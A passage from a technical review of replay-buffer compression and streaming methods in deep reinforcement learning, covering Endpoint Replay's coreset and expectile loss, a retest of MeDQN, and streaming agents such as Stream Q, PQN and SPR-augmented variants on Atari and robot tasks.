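3. When the temporary store holds ten transitions, or the episode ends, the agent combines them into one. The combined transition consists of the first state and action, the discounted sum of the rewards, and the last state with the action the agent took there.
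4. The agent adds this transition to the coreset and discards the steps in between.

In the main Atari setting, the recency buffer holds 10,000 transitions and the coreset holds 90,000. Since each coreset transition spans ten steps, together they reach back about 910,000 steps, almost as far as a recency buffer of a million transitions.

Each training batch contains 28 transitions from the recency buffer and 4 from the coreset. Panahi and colleagues found that this split worked well, and it also prevents the agent from overusing its old data. On Atari, the agent makes one update every four steps, so it draws each coreset transition about ten times before discarding it, compared with eight times for a transition in an ordinary DQN buffer. Dividing the batches in proportion to the sizes of the two stores would have raised the coreset figure to about 72.

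For recent transitions, the agent uses the ordinary Double DQN update. For coreset transitions, the target is

g + γ¹⁰ Q(s₁₀, a₁₀; θ⁻)

where g is the discounted sum of the ten rewards, s₁₀ is the last state and a₁₀ is the action the agent actually took there. This is a Sarsa target. The coreset may contain no transition in which the agent took the highest-valued action in s₁₀, so that action's value could be unanchored even though the state is not.

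### Correcting for worse play in the past

A 10-step transition records how an older version of the agent behaved. If that agent took ten steps to cover a distance that the current agent could cover in six, the stored rewards make the first action look worse than it now is. A single-step transition doesn't have this problem, because its one reward depends only on the stored action and chance.

Endpoint Replay counters this pessimism with an expectile loss, which gives more weight to errors where the target is above the estimate. If δ is the target minus the estimate, the loss is

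τδ² when δ is positive, and (1 − τ)δ² when δ is negative

With τ = 0.5, the expectile loss is half the ordinary squared error. Panahi and colleagues used τ = 0.7 throughout. If an action in a given state has targets of −10 and −6 equally often, minimizing squared error gives their average, −8, while minimizing the expectile loss with τ = 0.7 gives −7.2.

This is an improvement if the higher target came from better actions later, but a mistake if it came from luck. Suppose one action leads to −10 or −6 by chance, and another always leads to −7.5. The second is better on average, but the expectile loss puts the first at −7.2, which makes it look better.

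For this reason, Panahi and colleagues can prove that the method reaches the best policy only if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their proof is for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It assumes exact values instead of a network's estimates, and it requires each improvement to meet a condition that common exploration rules may not satisfy. Even in random environments, repeated expectile updates for a fixed policy always converge to a single set of values. Those values depend on the number of steps in each transition, unlike values computed with ordinary averages.

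Even in a deterministic environment, the agent's average return can fall before it improves. In an example from the paper, with τ = 0.9, the agent can take 5 points immediately or move to a second state. In that state, its current policy chooses an action worth −10 90% of the time and an action worth 100 the other 10%. Moving on is worth only 1 point on average, but its expectile value is 45, so the agent moves on and its average return falls from 5 to 1. The return stays lower until the agent learns to choose the 100 points every time.

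### Do unanchored values drift in practice?

Panahi and colleagues first tested the problem with a fixed policy, so that the correct values stayed the same. They used Pinball, in which the agent pushes a ball past obstacles to a goal and loses one point per step. They trained a Double DQN agent until it played well and recorded 1,000 transitions of its play. From these they made two coresets of about 100 transitions each, one of isolated single steps and the other of chained 10-step transitions. The transitions in both coresets ended at the same states.

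Two networks trained on the full data for 1,000 updates, then for 7,000 more on coresets, one with chained transitions and the other with isolated transitions. At the shared end states, the network with chained transitions learned values that matched the returns the agent had actually collected from there. A network that kept training on the full data also learned the correct values, but more slowly. With isolated transitions, the values diverged. These results are averages over 100 runs.

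The two coresets differ in return length as well as anchoring, since one contains single steps and the other contains 10-step returns, which depend less on the network's own estimates. A coreset of 10-step transitions with gaps between them, such as from step 0 to 10 and from step 20 to 30, would have helped separate the two effects, because it has long returns without anchored targets. The test also measured errors only at the states that the chained coreset trains, not at the nine in ten that it skips.

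In a second test, Panahi and colleagues trained a Double DQN agent with a recency buffer of 10,000 transitions for 50,000 steps, by which time it played well. They then replaced the buffer with a much smaller one, filled from the agent's own history, and let the agent keep playing and learning for another 50,000 steps. The Endpoint Replay version had a recency buffer of 100 transitions and a coreset of 900. Two other versions stored isolated transitions, one by keeping every tenth step and the other by reservoir sampling.

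All three agents got worse immediately after the change. The Endpoint Replay agent soon recovered, while the other two settled into a poorer policy. The errors at the end states also rose in all three, then fell with Endpoint Replay but kept rising in the other two. The researchers could measure these errors only roughly, by comparing the current values with returns from episodes the agent had already finished, but they averaged the results over 100 runs.

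This is useful evidence about forgetting because the agents had already learned to play well, so a failure to learn can't explain the decline. Interference probably started it by changing the values of states that the agent no longer trained on. Those values then served as targets, so the agent learned wrong values for states that were still in its buffer. The test did not include an agent with an ordinary recency buffer of 1,000 transitions, which would have shown how much of the decline comes from the smaller size alone.

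### Pinball with 500 and 1,000 transitions

The benchmark on Pinball started from untrained agents and lasted 100,000 steps, again with 100 runs for each method. The large recency buffer held 10,000 transitions, and the compressed buffers held 1,000 or 500. Endpoint Replay kept 100 transitions in its recency buffer at both sizes and used the rest for its coreset.

Endpoint Replay performed almost as well as the large buffer and better than a recency buffer of its own size. It also beat a small recency buffer with 10-step targets, so its advantage isn't explained by long returns alone. When the buffers shrank from 1,000 transitions to 500, both kinds of small recency buffer did worse, while Endpoint Replay's performance hardly changed. Reservoir sampling did poorly at both sizes.

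Endpoint Replay drew seven-eighths of each batch from the latest 100 transitions and the other four transitions from a coreset of older experience. With 1,000 places, the coreset reached back about 9,000 steps. The agent did better with these batches than with batches spread over the last 1,000 steps, as in a recency buffer of that size. A few old transitions in each batch seem to help a lot, provided that they cover enough of the past.

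### Twelve Atari games

Panahi and colleagues then compared the methods on twelve Atari games, with ten runs of 50 million frames per game. The large buffer held the usual million transitions, and the compressed buffers held 100,000 or 20,000. To combine results across games, the researchers rescaled each game's scores so that the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1.

With 100,000 transitions, Endpoint Replay had a higher combined score than the large buffer. It did better in six games, about equally well in one and slightly worse in five. Part of its lead comes from games in which even an ordinary small buffer beats a large one, so this result doesn't show that compression generally improves on a full history.

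With 20,000 transitions, a 50-fold compression, Endpoint Replay scored below the large buffer on the combined measure but did at least as well in five of the twelve games. The paper's abstract and summary say the method matches large buffers, and the summary overstates the result by extending this claim to 50 times less storage. The smaller version's 10,000 recent transitions and 10,000 coreset transitions reach back about 110,000 steps, roughly a ninth as far as the large buffer, so some loss of performance is unsurprising.

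The comparison with recency buffers of equal size was clearer. The researchers paired each Endpoint Replay run with a recency-buffer run on the same game and counted the wins. Endpoint Replay won 82 of 120 pairs with buffers of 100,000 transitions and 80 of 120 with buffers of 20,000. Both results are significant under a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided.

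The sign test treats the 120 pairs as independent, but ten come from each game. A method that won every pair in eight games and lost every pair in the other four would also win 80 of 120, and twelve flips of a fair coin give at least eight heads about one time in five. The results are therefore good evidence about these twelve games and weaker evidence about others.

The proof of optimality doesn't apply to the Atari games in these experiments because they were not deterministic. The games had a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating its previous one. The expectile loss worked anyway. Panahi and colleagues expect the method to tolerate a small amount of randomness, but advise against using it where randomness is high. They suggest lowering τ towards 0.5 during training as a possible remedy.

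### Which parts of the method matter

Panahi and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows in how many of the 120 Atari pairs the full method beat each reduced version.

| Reduced version | 100,000 transitions | 20,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error instead of the expectile loss | 79 | 93 |
| Highest-valued action instead of the action taken | 67 | 62 |
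| Isolated single steps instead of chained transitions | 109 | 96 |

Chaining made the largest difference, and the results on Pinball were similar. The result in the middle row is consistent with chance, so anchoring the action seems to matter little once the agent has anchored the state. The last row has the same weakness as the fixed-policy test, because the version tested there also used shorter returns and squared error.

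The last row helps explain why reservoir sampling scored well below Endpoint Replay on Atari at both sizes. By the end of a 12.5-million-step run, a reservoir with 90,000 places holds fewer than one in a hundred of the run's transitions, so the step after any given transition is almost always missing. About 92% of its contents are also more than a million steps old and come from earlier, mostly worse play, which could have hurt the agent too. But the version with isolated steps had newer data and still lost 109 of 120 pairs at the larger size, so old data is probably not the main cause.

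This is consistent with Isele and Cosgun's good results with reservoir sampling. Their agent stopped receiving data about old junctions when it moved on to new ones, so even imperfect targets for an old junction could be better than none. On Pinball and Atari, the agent keeps playing the same game.

The expectile loss won more pairs with a buffer of 20,000 transitions, where the oldest data was about 110,000 steps old, than with 100,000, where it was about 910,000 steps old. It also mattered more with the smaller buffer on Pinball. If the loss works by correcting for worse play in the past, it should instead help most when the coreset holds the oldest data. Win counts don't measure the size of the gains, but the pattern suggests that raising the value estimates also helps for some other reason. Using the same loss with the small recency buffer and its 10-step targets would have tested this.

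### How much memory the coreset saves

Panahi and colleagues measure buffer size in transitions, but on Atari a coreset transition can take more memory than an ordinary one. An efficient recency buffer stores only one new frame per transition, because consecutive four-frame states overlap. States ten steps apart share no frames, so the coreset needs four frames per transition, even if it stores the state shared by two successive transitions only once.

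By this count, 90,000 coreset transitions and 10,000 recent ones need 370,000 frames, or about 2.6 GB. A recency buffer of a million transitions needs about 7 GB, so memory use falls by a factor of 2.7 instead of 10. The version with 20,000 transitions needs 50,000 frames, or about 0.35 GB, a factor of 20 instead of 50.

This also affects the comparison with small recency buffers. A recency buffer of 100,000 transitions needs about 0.7 GB, roughly a quarter as much as Endpoint Replay with the same number of transitions. With the memory Endpoint Replay uses, an agent could have a recency buffer of 370,000 transitions, which the researchers did not test. On Pinball, a state is four numbers and consecutive states share nothing, so this problem doesn't arise.

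### The 2026 retest of MeDQN

MeDQN penalises new values that stray from the target network's. With a buffer of only 32 transitions, it had matched or beaten agents with large buffers on four small tasks, but a Double DQN version performed poorly in Panahi and colleagues' Pinball benchmark.

Pinball was a reasonable task for MeDQN(U), the random-state version, because Lan and colleagues recommend this version for low-dimensional states and a Pinball state has only four numbers. Panahi and colleagues found that MeDQN(U) did quite badly with a buffer of 32 transitions, so they gave it more memory than it was designed for, using buffers of 1,000 and 500, the same sizes as for Endpoint Replay. They tried penalty weights of 1, 2 and 4 with 30 runs each, then ran the best one, 2, another 100 times.

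They blame the random states, many of which are impossible in Pinball, for example because the ball would be inside an obstacle. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because MeDQN(U) beat DQN in Acrobot, where almost none of the randomly generated states are possible. Each Acrobot state includes the sine and cosine of two joint angles, and the squares of an angle's sine and cosine must add up to 1.

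The learning rate is another possible cause. Panahi and colleagues tuned it for the large recency buffer and used the same value, 0.002, for every method. In the original experiments, the best learning rate for MeDQN(U) differed from DQN's on all four small tasks:

| Task | DQN | MeDQN(U) |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Acrobot | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Catcher | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Pixelcopter | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |

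MeDQN's best value was ten times DQN's in one task and a tenth of it in another, so DQN's best value is a poor guide to MeDQN's. Lan and colleagues had also tuned MeDQN's update schedule and used a growing penalty. Panahi and colleagues do not say whether their penalty grew.

Endpoint Replay did well with the same borrowed learning rate, which counts in its favour. But its designers had chosen its other settings, including the 28-to-4 split, which they picked because it worked in their experiments. The retest therefore shows that MeDQN(U) can fail on a small task when it takes its learning rate from another method, but not how well it would do on Pinball with thorough tuning.

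The retest also left out MeDQN(R), the version that uses real states instead of random ones. Panahi and colleagues argue that avoiding random states would require a large buffer, but their MeDQN agent already had 1,000 or 500 real transitions. That may have been too few, since the penalty made little difference when Lan and colleagues gave MeDQN(R) a buffer of 1,000 transitions on the simplified version of Seaquest.

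Panahi and colleagues left MeDQN out of their Atari experiments to save computing time, because it had done so badly on Pinball. Atari would have been the most informative place to compare the methods, because MeDQN(R) had matched or beaten an agent with a buffer of a million transitions while storing only 100,000, the same number as the larger version of Endpoint Replay. Lan and colleagues had tested MeDQN(R) on five of the same twelve games, also for 50 million frames, but the two sets of scores don't establish which method is better because the baseline agents and settings were different.

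An agent could also combine the two methods. With a small buffer, MeDQN(R) can protect values only at recent states, but an Endpoint Replay coreset holds states from a period up to ten times as long. The agent could apply MeDQN's penalty at those states without storing anything more.

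## Learning with no replay buffer

A streaming agent learns from each transition once and then discards it. Q-learning originally worked this way. So did the online agent in Zhang and Sutton's grid world, which learned nothing once a network replaced its table. Since 2024, researchers have built streaming agents that score about as well as DQN on Atari. This is unexpected if small buffers fail because the network forgets, since an agent with no buffer should then do even worse.

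Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, call the usual failure of deep reinforcement learning without a replay buffer the "stream barrier". On Atari, DQN1, an ordinary DQN whose buffer and batch each hold one transition, soon failed in every game, and Q(λ), a classic streaming form of Q-learning, was unstable. Both agents did learn without old data on the simplified MinAtar games.

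Elsayed and colleagues blame the failures on occasional very large updates, on signals inside the network whose scale keeps changing, and on badly scaled inputs and rewards. DQN has these problems too, but averaging over a varied batch makes them less severe. Their own algorithm, Stream Q(λ), has neither a replay buffer nor a target network. At each step, it does the following:

1. It rescales the new state and chooses an action, usually the one with the highest estimated value.
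2. It rescales the reward and computes the TD error, using the current network for both the estimate and the target.
3. It adds the gradient of the estimate to a running record called an eligibility trace.
4. It changes the weights in proportion to the error and the trace, with a limit on the size of the change.
5. It discards the transition.

### Eligibility traces

One-step Q-learning passes a reward back by only one state per visit. DQN speeds this up by replaying stored transitions, which a streaming agent can't do. An eligibility trace lets one error correct the estimates for several recent states at once. If z is the trace and δ the TD error, the updates are

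z ← γλz + gradient of Q(s, a)

w ← w + αδz

where w stands for the weights. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier gradients fade. With λ = 0, only the current state's estimate is corrected directly.

Suppose an agent passes through states 1, 2 and 3, and receives a reward of 10 on leaving state 3, which ends the episode. It stores the values in a table, all starting at 0. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, each entry in the trace shrinks to 0.72 of its size at every step. The first error comes at the end of the episode and is 10, so a step size of 0.1 gives these results:

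| State | Trace when the reward arrives | New value with traces | New value without traces | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Without traces, state 1's value would not change until the third episode.

A trace needs only as much memory as the weights, however long the episode, but it fades quickly. Stream Q uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, so a gradient keeps about 10% of its influence after ten steps and 1% after twenty, which take 1.3 seconds at 15 decisions per second. The agent also clears the trace at the end of each episode and whenever it explores, because the rewards that follow an exploratory action no longer reflect the policy it is evaluating. Traces therefore help the agent learn from recent steps but can't keep it from forgetting values it learned minutes earlier.

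Eligibility traces can even increase interference. An update changes another state's value in proportion to the inner product of that state's gradient with the whole trace. If the last few dozen states had nearly identical gradients, the trace would be up to 1 / (1 − 0.792), or 4.8, times as long as a single gradient, and the same error would change other states' values by up to 4.8 times as much.

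### Limiting the size of each update

Elsayed and colleagues define an update's effective step size as the share of the error that it removes:

effective step size = (error before − error after) / error before

A value of 0.1 means the update removed a tenth of the error, and a value above 1 means it overshot and reversed the error's sign. An agent could prevent overshooting by trying an update, recalculating the error and reducing the step until the result was acceptable, but each attempt would need another pass through the network.

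Their optimiser, overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), uses a cheaper approximation. It sets the step size to

α = min( 1, 1 / (κ × max(|δ|, 1) × ‖z‖₁) )

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace and κ is 2 for Stream Q. Suppose this sum is 50 and the error is 3. The step size is then 1/300, and the absolute changes to all the weights add up to 3 × 50 / 300 = 0.5. If the error is 30, the step size falls to 1/3,000 and the total change is still 0.5. With an error of 0.3, the total change is 0.15.

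The total change can therefore never exceed 1/κ. For errors above 1, usually only the sign of the error matters, so a single unexpected reward can't ruin the network. The formula keeps the effective step size below 1/κ if the network is close to linear over the update and its gradients at successive states are similar enough. Neither condition always holds in a deep network.

A later version of the paper replaces ObGD with an optimiser that uses a running maximum to limit how far each update can move the weights.

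### Scaling the signals and starting with sparse weights

ObGD treats errors above and below 1 differently, so it matters whether a game awards points in ones or in thousands. Stream Q divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, so multiplying all the rewards in a game by 100 would leave the scaled rewards almost unchanged. Stream Q also subtracts a running mean from each input and divides by a running standard deviation. The agent can compute these statistics over everything it has seen without storing any transitions.

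Layer normalisation does something similar inside the network. For each input, it shifts and rescales the signals entering a layer's activation functions so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, signals of (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.2, 0, 1.2). Later layers then receive signals of a steady size even while the weights in earlier layers change.

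Stream Q also starts with 90% of the weights in each layer set to zero. This is the only component that Elsayed and colleagues say they chose to reduce interference. Training can later make the zeroed weights nonzero.

### Stream Q against DQN

In the first comparison, Stream Q and DQN each trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game. Stream Q's scores, averaged over ten runs, were higher than DQN's in nine games and lower in six. DQN had a replay buffer and used each transition about eight times, while Stream Q used each one once.

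The DQN scores came from the 2018 paper that introduced Rainbow, and the conditions differed. For example, Stream Q received unclipped rewards and its network had layer normalisation. In the Memory Merge study, layer normalisation and a different activation function were enough to beat plain DQN in most games, so plain DQN is a fairly weak baseline, and Rainbow would have been a stronger one.

On MinAtar, Stream Q performed about as well as DQN after 5 million steps, averaged over 30 runs. It did better than DQN1 and classic Q(λ) in most games.

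The later version of the paper extends the Atari comparison to 58 games, again with 200 million frames, and with 30 runs per game. It also tests Stream-SARSA, a version of Stream Q with Sarsa targets. The table shows median scores, where 0 means no better than random play and 1 is the best average return any compared method reached in that game.

| Agent | Median score |
|---|---|
| Stream-SARSA | 0.975 |
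| DQN with a buffer of a million transitions | 0.662 |
| Ordinary Q-learning without a buffer | 0.148 |
| DQN1 | Below 0.001 |

Poor tuning doesn't explain DQN1's failure. DQN1 and ordinary Q-learning both used the best of 30 configurations for each game, while Stream-SARSA used one configuration for all 58 games. However, the scale depends on which agents are compared, so a stronger replay-based agent would lower Stream-SARSA's score.

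Streaming agents are further behind on continuous control. On 50 simulated tasks, an actor-critic version called Stream-RAC had a median score of 0.519, compared with 1.0 for the better of SAC and PPO on each task. Picking the better of two agents favours the batch methods, but the gap is large.

### Which components matter

Elsayed and colleagues removed components one at a time from Stream AC, the family's main actor-critic algorithm. The agent stopped improving when they replaced ObGD with a carefully tuned Adam, a standard optimiser, and also when they removed the scaling of observations and rewards. Removing layer normalisation greatly reduced performance, while starting with dense weights only slowed learning.

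Stream AC also learned better with eligibility traces than without them. But in a classic actor-critic agent without bounded updates, traces worsened performance on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. This fits the calculation above, since a trace can make each update several times larger.

The ranking suggests that controlling update size and signal scale matters most, and that sparse starting weights matter less. But dense starting weights are only one possible source of interference, and the agent that started with them still had bounded updates and layer normalisation, which may also reduce interference.

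An experiment from another team suggests that Q-learning may not need ObGD if the other stabilisers are present. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) replaced ObGD in Stream Q with ordinary gradient descent and added a target network, calling the result streaming DQN. It scored lower than Stream Q on Atari but learned in most of their tests, and did better on Octax, another set of lightweight environments.

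### PQN: many games at once

Another way to replace the buffer is to play many copies of the game at the same time. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) did this with PQN (parallelised Q-network) in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. PQN also has no target network, and uses layer normalisation to keep training stable. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which builds on PQN, notes that dropping the buffer saves enough memory to run the whole of training on a graphics processor, which makes training much faster.

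PQN's targets are λ-returns, which can be calculated backwards from the end of a short run of play:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ [ λGₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

This is the usual one-step target when λ = 0 and the full discounted reward until the episode ends when λ = 1. Values in between have much the same effect as an eligibility trace, but the agent has to keep the latest few steps until it has computed their targets, so PQN is not strictly a streaming method.

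Playing several games in parallel provides some of the variety that a buffer would. An agent that plays 128 games at once and trains after every 32 steps in each collects 4,096 transitions per round, from many different points in the game. An event that occurs once in 5,000 steps has a 56% chance of appearing in that round. With a single game, the agent would need about four and a half minutes of play to collect as many transitions, and would have to store them until it had enough.

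In the two-state example, if some copies are in A while others are in B, the averaged update corrects both values. Training then leads to weights that are right for both states, as it does with random batches from a buffer. But the update covers only the situations that the copies are currently visiting. If every copy spends a long time in B, the network can forget A, just as it can with a single agent.

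One robot can't produce this variety because it can be in only one situation at a time, and its successive observations resemble one another however fast its computer is. A fleet of robots or a simulator could run in parallel, but a single robot learning after it leaves the simulator has to learn from one stream of observations.

The best available comparison of PQN with replay-based agents is the Memory Merge study, in which PQN won almost as many games as Memory Merge DQN after the same amount of play. Ly and colleagues point out that PQN was the only agent with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update and may have given PQN an advantage.

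### Learning more from each transition

An agent that can use each transition only once benefits from learning more from it than a single action value. Nilaksh and colleagues also trained their agent to predict future features. The network turns each screen into a feature vector, then predicts the vectors for the next five screens from the current one and the agent's actions. The loss is lower when the predicted vectors point in the same direction as the actual ones. This method, self-predictive representations (SPR), was first used in agents with replay buffers. The streaming version stores five states, slightly more than pure streaming allows.

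Consecutive screens are so alike that their SPR gradients tend to push the weights in the same direction. The agent therefore keeps a running average of past SPR gradients and removes the part of each new gradient that points along it. If the average points along (1, 0) and the new gradient is (3, 4), the agent uses (0, 4).

Stream Q needed a further correction because its Q-learning updates, made with ObGD, and the SPR updates often pushed the shared weights in opposite directions. The correction projects the SPR update a second time to remove any part that lies along the Q-learning update.

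The method was tested on 26 Atari games, with five runs per game. In the table, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's performance, and each score is the average of the middle half of all runs. QRC(λ) is a streaming method from 2025 that minimises a different error from ordinary Q-learning.

| Agent | 40 million frames | 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| QRC(λ) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| QRC(λ) with SPR and one projection | 0.62 | 0.80 |
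| Stream Q | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Stream Q with SPR and both projections | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Streaming DQN | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Streaming DQN with SPR | 0.22 | 0.51 |

SPR helped all three agents, but the gain for Stream Q is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. Adding SPR to Stream Q without the second projection lowered its score at 40 million frames to 0.13 or less. QRC(λ) reached 0.61 with SPR alone, and the first projection barely changed that score, though it helped more on MinAtar.

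The five stored states don't explain the gain by themselves, since streaming DQN's score rose only from 0.12 to 0.13 when its replay buffer held five transitions instead of one. Five consecutive transitions cover a third of a second of play, so this result provides little evidence about whether older experience would help.

Nilaksh and colleagues suggest that SPR works by producing richer features. They measured the features' effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they vary in. With SPR, it rose from 43 to 1,257 for QRC(λ) and from 466 to 913 for Stream Q. But for streaming DQN it rose only from 519 to 527, while the score almost doubled, so a higher rank can't be the whole explanation.

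The paper presents SPR as a way to close the gap left by the missing buffer. Its main results compare only streaming agents, so they don't show how much of the gap remains. They also don't show whether SPR reduces forgetting. The projections keep the SPR updates from repeating one another or opposing the current Q-learning update, but they don't protect the values of states the agent saw long ago.

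### Small devices and robots

Streaming is most useful on hardware that can't hold a large buffer. Elsayed and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong on a microcontroller, using 32 by 32 pixel images. Everything the agent kept between steps, including its weights, trace and running statistics, took up about 70 KB. That is enough memory for about 70 frames, while a buffer of a million frames would need about 1 GB.

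Stream AC was also trained on a physical robot with eight joints and a camera. A large pretrained vision network with fixed weights processed the images. Learning could therefore overwrite the control network but not the visual features, which removes one possible source of forgetting.

A trained robot may need to adapt when something breaks. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested this in simulation with Stream AC. They first trained a four-legged robot to walk to a goal, using ordinary batch training in parallel simulations. The robot then learned from a single stream for 500,000 steps under the same conditions and for another 1.5 million after a sudden change. They measured its success rate every 10,000 steps.

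The table shows the best streaming version for each change, alongside the better of two batch PPO agents. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Change | Before adapting | PPO, best test | Streaming, best test | Streaming, average test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg stuck | 6% | 49% | 97% | 75% |
| Goals moved | 0% | 9% | 85% | 44% |
| Slippery floor | 0% | 4% | 68% | 28% |

Streaming worked much better than PPO here, but PPO discards its data after each round of updates. The experiment therefore compares single updates with batches and doesn't show how a replay-based agent would have done. The choice of optimiser also mattered, as a streaming agent with Adam averaged no more than 19% in any of the three cases.

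Handling objects was harder than walking. With the settings that worked for walking, every agent was prone to diverge before anything had changed, and κ needed extensive retuning. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube, the best version reached 78% after the goal moved but then declined, averaging only 23% over the whole period. On a humanoid robot with impaired joints, the best result for moving a box was 25%, up from 8% before adapting.

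The decline on the cube task looks like forgetting, since the arm had learned to reach the new goal and then got worse without a further change. Noisy updates or a loss of plasticity could also explain it. Vitchutripop and colleagues say they studied only how well earlier training helps the robot adapt, and did not analyze forgetting. They could have tested for it simply by freeing the stuck leg at the end, switching off learning and checking whether the robot could still walk normally.

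### Does success without a buffer rule out forgetting?

At least some of the failures that researchers have blamed on forgetting with tiny buffers were probably caused by unstable learning. Stream Q matches DQN without storing any transitions, even though DQN1 fails with one. The components that the actor-critic version needed in order to improve all control the size of updates and signals.

But a stable agent can still forget. In the two-state example, ObGD's first update at B lowers Q(B) by 0.36 and Q(A) by 0.21, compared with 0.6 and 0.36 for the original update. The ratio between the two decreases is the same, so Q(A) still falls to 6.4 by the time Q(B) reaches 0. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that limiting large updates may reduce forgetting somewhat. In this example it only delays the drop in Q(A), which would help if the agent returned to A soon enough.

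In many games, the agent soon returns to familiar situations. Every episode of Pong begins in much the same way, so an agent that loses the value of an early position can relearn it a few minutes later, and its score may hardly suffer. But in the CartPole experiments by Kaplanis and colleagues, a skilled agent rarely saw a badly leaning pole, and ordinary streaming agents could not keep a good policy. Such cases could go unnoticed in an average over many Atari games.

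Stream Q starts with sparse weights to reduce interference, so it also isn't a clean test of learning without protection against forgetting. The actor-critic version learned more slowly when it started with dense weights, which is some evidence that interference still harmed learning. Measuring how well each version keeps old values would be more direct, but these studies mostly report returns. The later Stream-X paper also reports the number of inactive units, the effective rank and the growth of the weights. These statistics relate to plasticity, and according to the paper they don't establish even that.

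An experiment on Ant comes closest to testing retention. The floor switches between high and low friction every 2 million steps, for 20 million steps in total. Averaged over 60 runs, Stream AC kept recovering after the switches and improved over repeated visits to the same floor. SAC did not match this with any buffer size from one transition to a million. A smaller buffer sometimes helped SAC, so outdated experience was probably part of its problem, but not all of it.

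An agent that recovers may have remembered how to walk on the old floor or quickly relearned it, and 2 million steps leave plenty of time for relearning. Measuring its performance immediately after each switch, before any new updates, would help distinguish the two. For Stream Q, the interference measure that Liu and colleagues published in 2023 would be a good starting point. The measure uses stored test transitions, but the agent never trains on them, so it would still be learning from a stream.
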